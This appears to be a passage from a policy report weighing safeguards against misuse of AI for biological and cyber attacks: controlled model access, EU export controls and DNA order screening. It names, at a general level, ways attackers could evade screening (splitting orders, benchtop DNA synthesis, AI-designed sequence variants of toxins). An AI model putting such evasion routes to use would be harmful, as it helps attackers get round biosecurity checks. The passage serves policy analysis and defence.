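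Controlled access mainly burdens scientists, who use open models because they can inspect them, adapt them to new problems and repeat one another's work. A small laboratory may be unable to pay for a secure service, and someone has to decide which users to trust. Controlled access also protects less if other groups can build an equivalent model cheaply, as the students who made Boltz-1 did.

Export controls are a legal form of this remedy. Qureshi and colleagues note that the EU controls exports of some biotechnology but not of biological AI models, and suggest adding the models to the control list. Doing so could slow their spread to other countries, but it wouldn't address misuse inside the EU or recover models that are already public.

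Controlling access to language models works for verifier-driven systems only if those systems need a leading model. A company can watch for long, repetitive searches on its own service, but it can't see what someone does with a small open model on rented chips.

### Screening DNA orders

A person who designs a dangerous virus or toxin on a computer still has to make it, and often orders the DNA from a company. DNA companies can stop some attacks, whichever AI model the attacker used, by checking their customers and comparing each order with known dangerous sequences. This screening avoids having to decide which models the law should cover, and has little effect on harmless research with AI models.

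DNA companies spend time and money screening orders, and those that screen carefully may lose customers to those that don't. Screening therefore works best if many countries make it compulsory. An attacker could also evade screening by splitting an order between companies or using a machine that makes DNA in the laboratory.

Screening relies largely on similarity to known threats, so it may miss a protein that an AI model has designed to work like a known toxin but with a different sequence. Companies can improve their software to look for dangerous functions, but predicting function from sequence is uncertain. Stricter screening also flags more harmless orders, each of which an expert may have to review.

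Screening also protects only against attacks that need synthetic DNA. When a verifier-driven system finds a way to break into a computer network, the result is already working code, so the attacker doesn't need to order anything that could be screened.
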